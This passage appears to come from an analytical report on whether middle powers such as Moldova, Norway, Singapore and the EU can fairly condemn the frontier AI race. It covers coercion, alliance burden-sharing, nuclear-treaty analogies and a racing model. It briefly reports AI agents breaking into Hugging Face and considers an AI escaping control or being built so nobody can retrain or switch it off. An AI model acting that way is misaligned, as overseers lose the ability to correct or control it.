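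A rule on advanced chips came closer to a threat in November. According to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, exporters have needed an American licence since 19 November to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because Washington thinks chips sent there are more likely to be diverted to unauthorised users. The rule also covers data centres anywhere in the world that provide a lot of computing to Chinese companies. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It adds that the Commerce Department could impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion. That threat depends on how a country handles smuggling and Chinese customers, so a country could avoid it and still object to the race.

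The November rule raises a subtler worry for Singapore, which signed the Call. The philosopher David Zimmerman argued that even an offer can be coercive. In his example, an employer offers a starvation wage to a destitute person on an island while preventing anyone there from building a boat. The job is better than nothing, but the employer has blocked the better options. The Vanguard USA reports that the licence requirement exempts chips for American companies that meet reporting rules, so an American firm may find it easier to equip a data centre in Singapore than a Singaporean firm does. If Washington denied the licences and then offered Singapore American AI services, Zimmerman's argument would have some force. So far it has only required licences, and its stated aim is to keep chips from China. Singapore probably wouldn't have built a frontier model with the extra chips anyway.

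### One state and thirty

Refusing looks different when several states do it together. Suppose, using invented figures, that there are thirty bystander states of similar size, and each can buy the newest frontier models or make do with older ones. Refusing costs the average resident €60 a year in lost growth and €40 in weaker cyber defence. The race adds a one-in-20,000 yearly risk of death, which costs each resident €250 if we value risk as in the earlier calculation. If at least twenty states refuse, developers lose enough sales and investment to slow down, and the added risk halves. This saves every resident €125 a year, including those in states that kept buying.

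The table gives the yearly gain or loss for a resident of one state, compared with a world in which all thirty states buy.

| What the other 29 states do | This state buys | This state refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All buy | €0 | €100 loss |
| 19 refuse, 10 buy | €0 | €25 gain |
| All refuse | €125 gain | €25 gain |

A state that refuses alone pays €100 per resident and leaves the race as dangerous as before. If all thirty refuse, each resident gains €25. But a state does best if the others refuse and it keeps buying, so each government has a reason to wait for the others to refuse. A state's refusal makes its own residents better off only if exactly nineteen others have already refused.

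These results depend on how much a boycott would slow the race. A boycott is worthwhile here only if it removes more than 40% of the added risk, and it may not remove that much, because Anthropic's American sales could quickly replace its foreign ones. Removing 10% would be enough if the added risk were one in 5,000, but if it were one in a million, a boycott would never be worth €100.

States don't need to give up the models if a credible threat to do so is enough. Under LaForge and Orr's proposal, governments would offer access to their combined markets in exchange for testing and audits. If developers agreed, residents would keep the €100 and gain some of the safety. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) similarly argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that together they can keep a real choice. Washington might threaten the whole group as it threatened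 Canada. But thirty markets are harder to do without than one, and some members make things that American developers need.

So it seems unfair to blame Moldova for not refusing on its own. Kutz might still blame a state that meant to do its part in the race, but few customer states intend that. The group's position is different, because it could have done what no member could do alone. If a fallen tree traps a cyclist and it takes four people to lift it, a passer-by isn't at fault for failing to lift it herself, but she is at fault if she sees three other people nearby and doesn't call them over.

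By that standard, the fair criticism of Germany is that it has done too little to organise other buyers. The Call is a start, but its signatories attached no consequences to their requests, so a developer can ignore them without losing sales.

### Adoption as an opportunity

In *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, and Dean Ball, who has advised the White House on AI, argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. If they are right, a government that buys American models is pursuing an advantage it could have forgone, and it can't claim that it was forced to do so.

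This seems true of many purchases. Governments advertise their AI strategies as routes to prosperity, and it would be strange for them to call the same strategies surrender when the race comes up. But a voluntary purchase isn't consent to the race. Leicht and Ball also published their argument in February, four months before Washington cut off foreigners. A country that chooses to build its hospitals and ministries around American models this year may find it very hard to stop using them in ten years.

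Colburn discusses an alcoholic who will die early if he keeps drinking. One more drink is unlikely to kill him, so his decision to put down tonight's glass is still voluntary. Similarly, a ministry could usually refuse this year's upgrade without disaster. It becomes dependent through a series of decisions, most of which it could have made differently.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, let some states use AI without depending on its developers. Nobody else can switch off a copy on a state's own computers, and downloading one pays its developer nothing, which weakens the charge of complicity. The state still needs chips to run the model and people who understand it. How well this option works depends on how far the best models are ahead of free or cheap ones, a lead that Winter-Levy calls the frontier premium.

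If American models are only slightly better than the alternatives, a state loses little by refusing them, and one that buys them is plainly making a choice. In the scenario that Winter-Levy calls Chokepoint World, AI improves quickly, the gap is large, and Washington has the means and motive to restrict the best systems. The more the world resembles that scenario, the stronger a state's claim that it has no alternative. Open models will probably remain adequate for translating documents or reading scans for longer than for defending networks, because attackers may have the best models.

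### From Moldova to the European Union

Moldova has fewer than three million people, borders Ukraine and has had to fend off Russian cyberattacks. It buys its AI and supplies almost nothing that developers need. It could reasonably say that it had no acceptable alternative to buying AI for cyber defence, but not that it had to buy a chatbot that answers questions about parking permits. Even a state this dependent can therefore plead necessity for only some of its purchases.

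Singapore is rich and can hire its own experts, and it could run open-weight models for most purposes. To do more, it needs American permission under the chip rule. But its investment company GIC put money into Anthropic, and a country doesn't need to own part of an AI developer to keep basic services running. A claim that Singapore had no choice would therefore be much stronger for its dependence on the US for chips than for its Anthropic shares.

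Refusing to take part would be expensive for Germany but bearable. It would lose some growth, and its exporters would complain that foreign rivals had better tools. Its position is therefore close to that of the banker with the boat, except in parts of cyber defence. Germany's refusal alone would change little, but it has more influence than most states over whether others refuse too.

The European Union has the weakest excuse. It has about 450 million people, and its rules apply to any company that sells there. Its AI Act already forbids some uses of AI, and American developers still want its customers. Winter-Levy thinks that an indispensable position in the supply chain is valuable in almost every future, and the EU has one through ASML, which is based in a member state. The EU would face consequences for using that position, probably including American tariffs, and its 27 governments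 would first have to agree. But any difficulty in agreeing comes from the governments themselves, so it can't excuse them as a threat from Washington might.

### What a constrained state gets back

Whether Moldova can restore its claims by showing that it had no choice depends on what weakened them. Kiener distinguishes coercion that wrongs its victim, coercion that reduces the victim's blame, and coercion that cancels the victim's consent. A threat can do some of these without doing the others. Someone who threatens to break your window unless you kill a stranger wrongs you, but the threat does not excuse the murder. The same threat may also be too minor to cancel a contract you signed because of it.

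Moldova's right not to be endangered was at risk only from the argument that buying AI gave it up. That argument fails even for voluntary purchases, so coercion is a second defence against it. The defence would matter much more if Moldova had signed a document expressly accepting the risks because someone had threatened to cut off its cyber defences. (International law has its own rules about treaties made under threat.)

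Showing that Moldova was constrained as a customer doesn't give it a say in how fast developers race. But the threat would give it an additional complaint, because being threatened into silence is a separate wrong from the danger it wanted to complain about.

The effect on compensation is larger. Olsaretti (2008) argues in *The Concept of Voluntariness*, a reply to Colburn's paper of the same title, that people shouldn't bear the costs of choices they made because they had no acceptable alternative. If Moldova bought a model because it needed one to protect its power grid, its supplier can't fairly tell it to live with the consequences. But having no acceptable alternative doesn't entitle anyone to keep the profits. A man who carries a robber's loot at gunpoint is innocent, and he still has to give back any share he receives. Norway has a weaker claim to sympathy over its gains from technology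 shares, since nobody forced its fund to buy them.

Coercion does least to settle whether a state is entitled to blame others. If Todd is right that standing depends on commitment, a coerced purchase is no evidence of whether the buyer cares about safety, so it can't count for or against the buyer. A government might buy under pressure and still be delighted with the product, as Grace was delighted to empty her employers' safe. To find out whether it cares, we could look at what it does when nobody is pressing it, such as whether it tests its own models.

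A government may also be to blame for having become dependent. Colburn says that someone who acts non-voluntarily out of ignorance isn't responsible for that act, but can still be held culpable for failing to inform herself earlier. A ministry that ignored open-weight alternatives for ten years could face the same criticism, even if it has no choice by the time the supplier raises the price or Washington sends another letter.

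## Sheltering under a leader's security guarantee

Norway could swap an American chatbot for a free open-weight model, but it couldn't easily replace the American armed forces. Norway has fewer than six million people and a border with Russia, and it has relied on NATO since 1949. An American official who has read the Call could tell Norway's prime minister that Norway asked the United States to be strong, and that this now requires being ahead in AI.

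### The burden-sharing argument

NATO members have long argued about how to share the burden of defence, and in 2025 they agreed to work towards spending 5% of national output on defence and related security by 2035. They usually count the burden in money, troops and bases, but the official would add danger. Norway wants the United States to be strong enough that nobody dares to attack Norway. Armed forces increasingly use AI to find targets, steer drones and protect networks, so a country that fell behind in AI could lose its military lead too. The official argues that the United States can stay ahead of China only by moving fast, which is dangerous for everyone. On this view, if Norway wants the protection, it should accept its share of the danger and not reproach the Americans for it.

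Alex Karp, who runs the American defence software company Palantir, holds a similar view. Capri (2026) reports in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* that Karp rejects the idea that middle powers should lead on AI safety. For Karp, AI safety simply means that America and its allies win the innovation race.

This argument is harder to dismiss than the one about hospitals buying software. Norway signed a treaty asking for defence, and defence is hard to do without. Klosko thinks the principle of fair play can bind people who receive physical security even if they never asked for it. The official also doesn't have to claim that Norway has agreed to everything. Suppose a businesswoman hires a bodyguard who drives at high speed to get her away from gunmen. She can't complain about being thrown around in the back seat, but a pedestrian he nearly hits can complain about his driving.

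The argument's weakest step is the link between American protection and the speed of American AI development. Norway mainly fears Russia, which has no leading AI developer, while America's rival in AI is China. The United States could fall behind China and still deter Russia, unless China gave Russia its best systems. The argument applies better to Japan and South Korea, which need the United States to be able to deter China, but neither was on the Call's launch list. Among the signatories, it probably applies best to Australia, which relies on the United States partly because of China.

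### Norway and the nuclear ban

For decades, allies of the United States have complained about nuclear weapons while relying on them. In March 2013 Norway, one of these allies, hosted a conference in Oslo on what nuclear weapons do to people. More than 120 states came, but the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) stayed away. The chair concluded that no state or international body could deal adequately with the immediate emergency after even one detonation.

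Mexico and Austria hosted further conferences, and 122 states voted in 2017 to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons. Norway had voted against opening the negotiations and took no part in them. Shortly before the vote on opening them, the United States had sent its allies a paper arguing that a ban was at odds with NATO's policy on deterrence. The treaty forbids its members to threaten anyone with nuclear weapons, or to encourage others to do so, and NATO's defence of Norway rests partly on such a threat. Norway sent observers to the treaty's first meeting in 2022 but didn't join the treaty.

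Some campaigners for the ban thought governments like Norway's were hypocritical. Richard Lennane, who ran a small campaign group called Wildfire, called them "weasels" because they wanted other countries to give up nuclear weapons but still wanted the United States to keep some ready to defend them.

The charge looks fair, because Norway helped start a movement and then voted against its main result. It changed course partly because a Conservative-led government replaced Jens Stoltenberg's Labour-led one in October 2013. But Stoltenberg himself later became NATO's secretary general and opposed the ban treaty, so the tension isn't only between parties.

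The charge is weaker against the conference itself. The effects of a nuclear explosion on a city don't depend on who funds a conference about them, and Norway could consistently say that it relied on these weapons and that they were terrible. Declining to sign the treaty was at least honest. Signing it while relying on American warheads for protection would have been worse, because Norway would have been breaking its promise.

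The Call resembles the Oslo conference more than the ban treaty, since it asks for testing and shared information but is not binding. Norway's position would be harder to defend if other states drafted a treaty to slow frontier AI and Norway refused to join because it wanted the Americans to keep their lead. Critics could then say that it prefers winning the race to ending it. Norway could still demand more caution, but it could hardly condemn the Americans for racing.

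### New Zealand's choice

New Zealand signed the ANZUS mutual defence treaty with the United States and Australia in 1951. David Lange's Labour government, elected in 1984, refused to let nuclear-armed or nuclear-powered ships into its ports. The US Navy would not say which of its ships carried nuclear weapons, so the two governments were soon in dispute.

The United States and New Zealand spent two years looking for a compromise. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to End Defense of N. Zealand* describes a 40-minute meeting in a Manila hotel in June 1986, where Lange refused a last appeal from the American secretary of state, George Shultz. "We part company as friends, but we part company," Shultz told reporters. In August the United States suspended its obligations to New Zealand. According to *U.S. suspends treaty tie* (1986), in Christchurch's The Press, Shultz said that New Zealand had chosen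 to withdraw "as it has the right to do". New Zealand's parliament made the ban law in 1987.

Americans made the burden-sharing complaint at the time, accusing New Zealand of wanting the benefits of an alliance without welcoming even one of their ships (International Churchill Society, 2015). Writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Fisher (1986) argued in *Responding to New Zealand's Challenge to Western Security in the South Pacific* that the policy had undermined the region's defences.

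The complaint had some merit, since an alliance can't work if every member refuses the inconvenient parts. But New Zealand's ports mattered little to the American military. The Wilson Center's *New Zealand's Anti-Nuclear Legislation and the United States in 1985*, which draws on CIA and National Security Council papers, shows that American officials mostly feared that more valuable allies, such as Australia, would copy the ban. Te Ara, New Zealand's official encyclopedia, also names Japan. So a small ally that insisted on inspecting American AI might get a harsher response than its size would suggest.

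According to the Nautilus Institute, Lange insisted that he never wanted to break the alliance, and argued that nuclear weapons were both unnecessary for New Zealand's defence and morally indefensible. He wanted protection without nuclear weapons. A state can object to a particular means of protection while still wanting to be protected, and its protector can refuse to provide protection on those terms.

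The United States did decline, and New Zealand lost the guarantee but kept its right to object to nuclear weapons. Lange had argued against them in a debate at the Oxford Union in 1985, and he was just as entitled to repeat the argument after the Manila meeting. If Norway refuses its share of the burden, the equivalent step would be for the United States to stop defending it. That would be a serious loss, but it wouldn't make it acceptable to expose Norwegians to an AI catastrophe.

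New Zealand faced little danger when it gave up its shelter, so it is weak support for critics who might cite it as proof that a sincere government can do so. The International Churchill Society notes that the country's only security worry for years had been instability in Southeast Asia, which had passed. Leaving NATO would be far more dangerous for Norway, so staying in is weaker evidence of how much it cares.

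Norway has also refused some means of defence without losing the rest. Since the late 1950s it has refused nuclear weapons on its soil in peacetime. Since 1975 its governments have said they assume visiting warships carry none, and they have not demanded proof. Washington accepted this, perhaps because it let the US Navy keep its secrets.

### The Marshall Islands in court

The Marshall Islands, in the Pacific, had even more reason to complain about nuclear weapons and relied even more on the country it complained about. The United States exploded 67 nuclear weapons there between 1946 and 1958, while it governed the islands for the United Nations. Under a compact in force since 1986, it is responsible for their defence. It also test-fires long-range missiles from California towards Kwajalein, an atoll in the islands where it has a base.

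On 24 April 2014 the Marshall Islands took nine nuclear-armed states to the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court for disputes between states. It accused them of failing to negotiate in good faith to end the nuclear arms race, a duty set out in Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It also sued the United States in an American court. Only India, Pakistan and Britain had accepted the international court's jurisdiction in advance. The Marshall Islands invited the other six, including its protector, the United States, to accept it for these cases, and none did.

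The court dismissed the remaining three cases in October 2016. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it (International Court of Justice, *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race*, 2016). The Wire, an Indian news site, reports that India won by nine votes to seven.

The court held that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands sued. A dispute required that Britain knew, or couldn't have been unaware, that the Marshall Islands accused it of breaking the law. In 2013 the Marshall Islands' foreign minister had only urged nuclear states to "intensify efforts". In February 2014 its delegation told a conference in Mexico that nuclear states were failing in their legal obligations, but Britain wasn't there, and the delegation hadn't specified what Britain had done wrong. The judges accepted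 that the suffering caused by nuclear tests gave the islands "special reasons for concern", but said the islands still had to show that a dispute existed.

In its written argument, the Republic of India (2015) had tried to use the Marshall Islands' voting record against it. Between 2003 and 2012, the Marshall Islands had voted once for a yearly UN resolution calling for negotiations on a nuclear weapons convention and had opposed it or abstained nine times, while India had always supported it. India said that this showed "the artificiality" of the islands' claim, and that they had changed their vote only when they were thinking of going to court.

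This didn't decide the case. The Wire reports that the judges at the International Court of Justice declined to treat the votes as proof of insincerity, because a resolution can contain many propositions and a vote on it doesn't show a state's view of each one. In the British case, the Marshall Islands had tried to use votes too, to show that it and Britain disagreed, and the judges gave the same answer. They left open the possibility that votes could be relevant evidence in other circumstances, especially if governments explained them.

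India's point still matters for the right to condemn, because a government that declined for years to support negotiations and then blamed others for not negotiating might well look uncommitted. But the votes may have reflected the islands' dependence on the United States more than their opinion of nuclear weapons. Marianas Variety's *Marshall Islands changes Ukraine vote* describes how they voted in lockstep with the Americans for decades on a different subject, the Middle East. Suing the country that defends you is also a big risk to take just for show. On Todd's test of commitment, the lawsuit probably outweighs the votes.

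American protection also didn't count against the islands in these rulings. Britain raised five objections to the case against it, none about that protection. In *Republic of the Marshall Islands v. United States*, McKeown (2017) gave three reasons for dismissal, writing for a panel of appeal judges. American courts couldn't enforce Article VI directly, they therefore couldn't remedy the islands' injuries, and negotiating disarmament was the president's job. The US government acknowledged that the treaty bound it under international law.

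The evidence is limited because the judges never reached the question of whether the nuclear states had broken the law, so they didn't have to decide whether a protected state has a weaker claim. An individual judge might well care about a complainant's past, as André Gros did in 1974 when Australia complained about French nuclear tests.

The cases suggest that an ally's politeness can weaken a later legal claim. Like the foreign minister's statement in 2013, the Call contains no accusation against any state. To take a racing state to court, a signatory would need a legal duty to rely on, since AI has no equivalent of Article VI. It would also have to tell that state plainly what it had done wrong, which is easier for a country that doesn't depend on that state's army.

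### What asking for defence commits an ally to

The American nuclear stockpile peaked in 1967 at more than 31,000 warheads. It now holds fewer than 4,000, and the United States has promised to defend Norway throughout. So a Norwegian who wanted American protection in 1967 wasn't necessarily asking for all 31,000. Similarly, Norway may need the Americans to have good cyber defences and capable drones, but this doesn't show that it needs them to skip six months of testing on their next AI model.

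The table puts this into figures, all of them invented. It gives the yearly expected deaths per 100,000 Norwegians.

| | From war | From hurried AI development | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Racing, without American protection | 50 | 5 | 55 |
| Racing, with American protection | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| Careful development, with American protection | 10 | 0 | 10 |

On these figures, American protection cuts Norway's total deaths from 55 to 13 even during a race. Racing cuts deaths from war from 10 to 8 but adds five deaths of another kind. A complaint about the race depends on the last two rows, where racing leaves Norway worse off, although the official could cite the first two as a reason for Norway to be grateful. Norway would benefit from the race only if racing prevented more than five deaths from war. Taiwan might meet that condition. Kenya, which has no American guarantee, would bear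 the same five deaths and get nothing in return.

A protector may also have helped to create the danger it guards against. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane on its way to Bodø, in northern Norway, and threatened the countries whose bases such flights used. Norway protested to Washington and stayed in NATO. It needed protection from a Soviet threat that the Americans had made worse. AI could put Norway in a similar position. Strategists already discuss attacking data centres to stop a rival's AI project, and Microsoft will soon be renting a data centre at Narvik, also in northern Norway.

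Norway still owes a share of the burden, because Russia would threaten its neighbours even without an AI race. But if American rivalry adds to the danger, the United States can't count all of its protection as a favour.

Being bound to a protector may even strengthen an ally's claim to a say in the protector's AI policy. Norway can't leave NATO at short notice, and a war over AI between the United States and China could reach it through the alliance. NATO recognised a similar problem in the 1960s and set up its Nuclear Planning Group, where members without nuclear weapons discuss nuclear policy with those that have them. India made a related point in its case with the Marshall Islands, calling states that rely on another's nuclear deterrent essential stakeholders in disarmament talks. Allies have no comparable role when the US government decides how fast American AI companies may go.

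The official might answer that consultation is the reward for sharing the burden, so Norway has to choose between having a say and complaining. But people who are consulted normally use the chance to object. Giving Norway a say also shouldn't mean denying Kenya one, since Kenyans' claim rests on the danger they face, not on loyalty to the United States.

### When the danger comes from the protector

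Nuclear deterrence protects Norway by making an enemy afraid to attack, but it can also go wrong by accident. In January 1995, Russian officers briefly thought a research rocket launched from northern Norway might be an American missile. Even then, the danger arose because one side feared the other.

Loss of control over an AI system doesn't require an enemy. OpenAI's agents didn't need a rival state's involvement to break into Hugging Face. If a much more capable system escaped, American military strength might not help, and the system might be running on American computers. A bodyguard who drives fast to escape gunmen is doing his job. But if he keeps a bomb in his client's house and doesn't know how to defuse it, it's hard to call the risk to her a fair exchange for his protection.

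The official can say that the bomb is there to frighten off the gunmen. This would be a good reply if nothing safer would frighten them off, and if building the bomb slowly would let the gunmen build one first. He would then need to show that the risk of losing to China is greater than the risk of losing control of AI. That is the main dispute about the race, and Norway's NATO membership doesn't settle it.

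AI could also give the leader power over its own allies. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle very advanced AI, has published a plan for middle powers that starts from this worry. It gives the example of a United States that develops superintelligence and ends up producing 99% of the world's economic output. Alliances work partly because each side needs the other, and a country that rich would hardly need Norway's airfields or Dutch machines.

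The figure is an extreme illustration, and Forethought also gives reasons to doubt it. AI needs factories, skilled people and trusted brands to create value, and most of these are outside the United States. Competition between AI companies could also keep their prices low. But allies have already seen an American president put pressure on a friend. In January 2025 Donald Trump refused to rule out military force or economic pressure to gain control of Greenland, which is part of the Kingdom of Denmark, a NATO member.

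The burden-sharing argument is much weaker if domination is a real possibility. The official wants Norway to accept some danger now in return for protection later. If the race could leave the Americans with no reason to provide that protection, Norway is entitled to ask what it will get for accepting the danger.

### What allies could demand in return

Forethought thinks allies should help the United States beat China, and should use their leverage while the United States still needs them. They would first secure access to frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces. To get it, they could host data centres, invest in the developers, and support American foreign policy. They would also need an alternative, and China is the only one Forethought sees. They would therefore have to be ready to sell chips and chipmaking equipment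 to China if Washington cut off their access, which Forethought admits is far outside what politicians now discuss.

The United States might not keep a promise of access once it had superintelligence. Forethought therefore suggests giving allies kill switches so they could destroy American data centres if Washington broke the deal. It credits the idea to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

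If allies saw the United States heading for total dominance, they would first demand a pause or slowdown. They would also demand that any superintelligence be built to refuse to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. Americans could still grow much richer than everyone else under these terms. Forethought thinks accepting them might be a small sacrifice for the United States, since ruling other countries isn't one of its important goals.

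It also acknowledges that the promise would hold only if no future American government could retrain the system, switch it off, replace it with a stronger one or pass a law to get round it. The United States would have to hand over military and political power to an AI permanently. Checking such a promise would be more like predicting the winner of a civil war than inspecting a machine. The arrangement would also create the kind of AI that people who worry about loss of control fear, one that nobody can correct or switch off. If its makers got its goals slightly wrong, the allies would be protected from Washington but not from the AI.

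The more modest demands seem better. Forethought wants allies to start now, while they have more leverage, by asking to see the rules for how AI models used by the US government behave, and by insisting that military AI obey international law. They could also demand the independent testing that the Call requests.

Capri proposes applying less pressure and building more institutions. He thinks both superpowers have put their own advantage ahead of safety, which leaves the work to middle powers. His model is CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European states fund and run together under a treaty. Middle powers would pool money, share infrastructure and jointly oversee high-risk AI. He accepts that long-standing alliances and distrust of Beijing will lead them to work with Silicon Valley first, though he wants them to keep talking to China. His plan is easier to start than Forethought's,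 but it gives the racers little reason to cooperate.

These proposals would affect an ally's complaint differently. If Norway helped the Americans go faster in exchange for better access, it would have done what the official now wrongly accuses it of, and its complaint about hurry would be hard to take seriously. If it made its help conditional on testing or a slower pace, it would be sharing the burden of defence while asking for less danger. Forethought's plan contains both kinds of bargain, but Forethought also warns that stronger middle powers might make war or reckless competition more likely, and that alarming them about superintelligence could speed up the race.

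Washington might punish an ally that made such demands alone, as it punished New Zealand. But it did so because it feared that Japan and Australia would follow New Zealand's example. If several allies made the demand together, punishing one would no longer work as a warning. The United States could withdraw its guarantee from all of them, but it would then face China with far fewer allies.

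## Wanting to race and imposing the risk of a race

An ally that bargains for access to American AI still depends on it, and some governments would rather build their own. The United Arab Emirates, India, Canada and the European Union all spend public money on developing AI, and their politicians talk about catching up. A critic can say that such a government dislikes the race only because it is losing, and would race too if it had enough chips and engineers. On this view, its complaint amounts to asking the leaders to wait while it catches up.

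The critic is guessing what a government would do in other circumstances, and may be right. If so, the accusation, like other accusations of hypocrisy, would threaten only the government's entitlement to condemn the racers, not its people's right to safety. But wanting to race puts nobody in danger, so it isn't obvious that the government should lose even that entitlement.

### Blaming others for what you would do yourself

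Neal Tognazzini and Justin Coates call it subjunctive hypocrisy to blame someone for something you haven't done but would do in their place. Todd discusses the idea in *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame*, comparing Simon, the shopkeeper who shoplifts but is enraged when somebody shoplifts from him, with two other shopkeepers. Sebastian has set out to shoplift several times, but each time his car broke down or the shop was closed. Samuel has never tried because, to his regret, he has no car and there is nothing worth stealing within walking distance. Todd thinks neither man is any more entitled than Simon to be outraged at a thief, because only luck separates the three, and he doubts that luck can determine how a person stands with respect to morality.

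An aspirant state resembles Samuel because it would like to race but lacks the means. Adam Piovarchy builds on Todd's account in *Situationism, subjunctive hypocrisy and standing to blame*. He discusses Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which ordinary volunteers gave a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. Piovarchy thinks the volunteers deserved blame because they could have refused with little sacrifice. But most people would have obeyed for similar reasons, so he concludes that at least 80% of us lack the standing to blame them. By the same reasoning, if most governments would race in America's position, most governments lack the standing to condemn America for racing.

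Isserow (2022), in *Subjunctive Hypocrisy*, thinks that far too many people would lose standing to blame others if they lost it whenever they would have done the same thing. She uses Thomas Nagel's example of a concentration camp officer and a second German, who would have become one if he hadn't moved to Argentina on business in 1930. Isserow thinks the emigrant may condemn the officer. If he may not, hardly anyone may, since Milgram's results suggest that many of us would fail some equally hard test. She also imagines Adam, whose wife has cheated on him. A stranger who can see other possible worlds tells Adam that he cheated too in the nearest world where he faced the same temptation. The news might make Adam a little more forgiving, but it would be strange if it cancelled his right to be angry.

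Isserow therefore adds a condition to Todd's account. Critics lose standing only if they have shown that they lack commitment to the value at stake, and still lack it. They can show this without committing the wrong themselves, for instance by planning it or by dismissing other people's efforts to prevent it. In one of her cases, Molly and Naomi each decide to humiliate a boy if he invites her to the school prom. He happens to ask Molly first, and she humiliates him. Naomi hasn't humiliated anyone, but she has no standing to blame Molly, because she had made the same decision. She would have kept her standing if humiliating him had been only a passing thought.

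If she is right, the critic's guess about what Kenya would do with a trillion dollars' worth of chips is irrelevant. A government that has adopted a plan to race is in Naomi's position, and both philosophers would deny it the right to condemn. But a plan to build a frontier model is not necessarily a plan to race. Bystanders complain about hurry, so a cabinet that means to train a large model, test it for as long as the tests take and accept finishing fifth hasn't decided to do what it complains about.

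An American official might argue more generally that any government with America's lead would behave as America does. Todd notes that when we say anyone would have done the same, we are usually asking whether the person deserves blame at all. The official would then be excusing Washington, not accusing Abu Dhabi. The excuse is also awkward, because if no government able to race can resist doing so, that is a strong reason for outside testing of the kind the Call's signatories want.

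### Intention, preparation and attempt

Intending a crime is not an offence in England. Since 1981 a person has been guilty of an attempt only if they have done something "more than merely preparatory". The police once arrested a man carrying an imitation gun and a threatening note about a yard from the door of a post office. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for attempted robbery because he had never gone in. In another case, a man bought a shotgun, sawed off the barrel, climbed into his rival's car and pointed the gun at him. The court upheld his conviction for attempted murder, though the judges thought buying and shortening the gun had only been preparation. Many American states draw the line earlier, at a "substantial step" towards the crime.

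By the English standard, a national AI strategy would count as intention and buying chips as preparation. An attempt at what bystanders complain about would be something like starting an enormous training run while skipping safety checks to save time. As of late 2026, no aspirant is known to have reached that stage.

The law waits this long partly because people can change their minds and partly because they pose little danger until they act. Both reasons apply to states that only aspire to race, since a state without a frontier model can't lose control of one and can still decide to be careful when it develops one.

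People lose the standing to blame earlier than this. Naomi would have committed no offence, yet she has lost the right to be indignant with Molly. So a government might lose the right to condemn the racers while it is still writing its strategy, years before it exposes anyone to danger.

### What the aspirants are building

The aspirants' programmes are small compared with those of the leading companies, and they aim mostly at useful products.

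| Aspirant | Main public effort | Declared purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United Arab Emirates | Falcon models. The largest early one (2023) used up to 4,096 chips in training. | Leading the world in AI by 2031, and AI throughout government |
| India | IndiaAI Mission, approved in 2024: about $1.25 billion over five years, and about 38,000 chips by the end of 2025 | Models in Indian languages, and cheap computing for researchers and start-ups |
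| Canada | A computing strategy launched in 2024: up to C$2 billion | Computing within Canada for its researchers and companies |
| European Union | OpenEuroLLM, begun in 2025: €37.4 million | Open models covering the EU's official languages |

India's and Canada's programmes together come to about 2% of the $141.1 billion Anthropic alone had raised by June 2026. India's 38,000 chips serve a whole country, while Microsoft will rent 30,000 newer ones at Narvik.

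Two other projects are larger. The Emirates plan a one-gigawatt computing cluster near Abu Dhabi with OpenAI as its main user, so it may help an American leader more than it helps Falcon. In 2025 the European Commission proposed raising €20 billion for several "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, to train very large models. If Europe builds them, it will come closer to the frontier than any other aspirant discussed here.

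None of these plans names superintelligence as its goal. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) think that only rich states in control of AI laboratories, data centres and chip factories could build it first. They name the United States with its allies, and perhaps China. They also think a country can try to stay generally ahead in technology without racing to superintelligence. That distinction helps Merz and Jetten, whose pledge to put Europe back in the AI race is a critic's best evidence that bystander states want to race. Most politicians who talk like this seem to mean that they want successful companies.

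### How close a rival has to be

A state that wants to race could add to the danger without ever building a frontier AI model, if it made the leaders hurry. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show when this would happen.

Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, its AI has an 80% chance of working and a 20% chance of causing a disaster. A team's own success is worth 1 to it, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's success is worth 1 minus the team's enmity. Enmity is 0 for a team that doesn't care who wins and 1 for a team that thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

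Suppose that everyone can see everyone else's capability. Call the leader's safety *s*, its lead over the nearest rival *Δ*, and the enmity between teams *e*. The rival can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*, which is then roughly the payoff it can expect. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader's AI works with probability *s*. Overtaking is worthwhile when

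*s* − *Δ* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *Δ*/*e*.

If the leader is any safer than *Δ*/*e*, its lead divided by enmity, the rival will cut its precautions and overtake. The leader also wants its AI to work, so it chooses exactly *Δ*/*e*, or full safety if *Δ*/*e* is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same result.

With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.8 and the risk of disaster is 20%. The rival could win by cutting its safety to 0.4, which would be worth 0.4 to it, but letting the leader win is worth the same 0.4 (0.8 × 0.5). If the leader tried a safety level of 0.9, the rival could win with a safety level of 0.5, which would be worth more to it than the 0.45 it would get by losing.

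If a third team enters a full point behind the leader, nothing changes, because the leader is already worried about a much closer rival. If it enters only 0.2 behind, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 0.4, and the risk of disaster rises from 20% to 60%. A newcomer close enough to worry the leader can therefore make the race more dangerous without winning or even cutting its own precautions much.

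On these assumptions, India's and Canada's programmes currently impose no risk on anyone, even if their ministers want to race. The leaders in AI are hurrying because of each other. But a European programme that caught up with them would put everyone in more danger, including Europeans, even if its engineers were as careful as the Americans.

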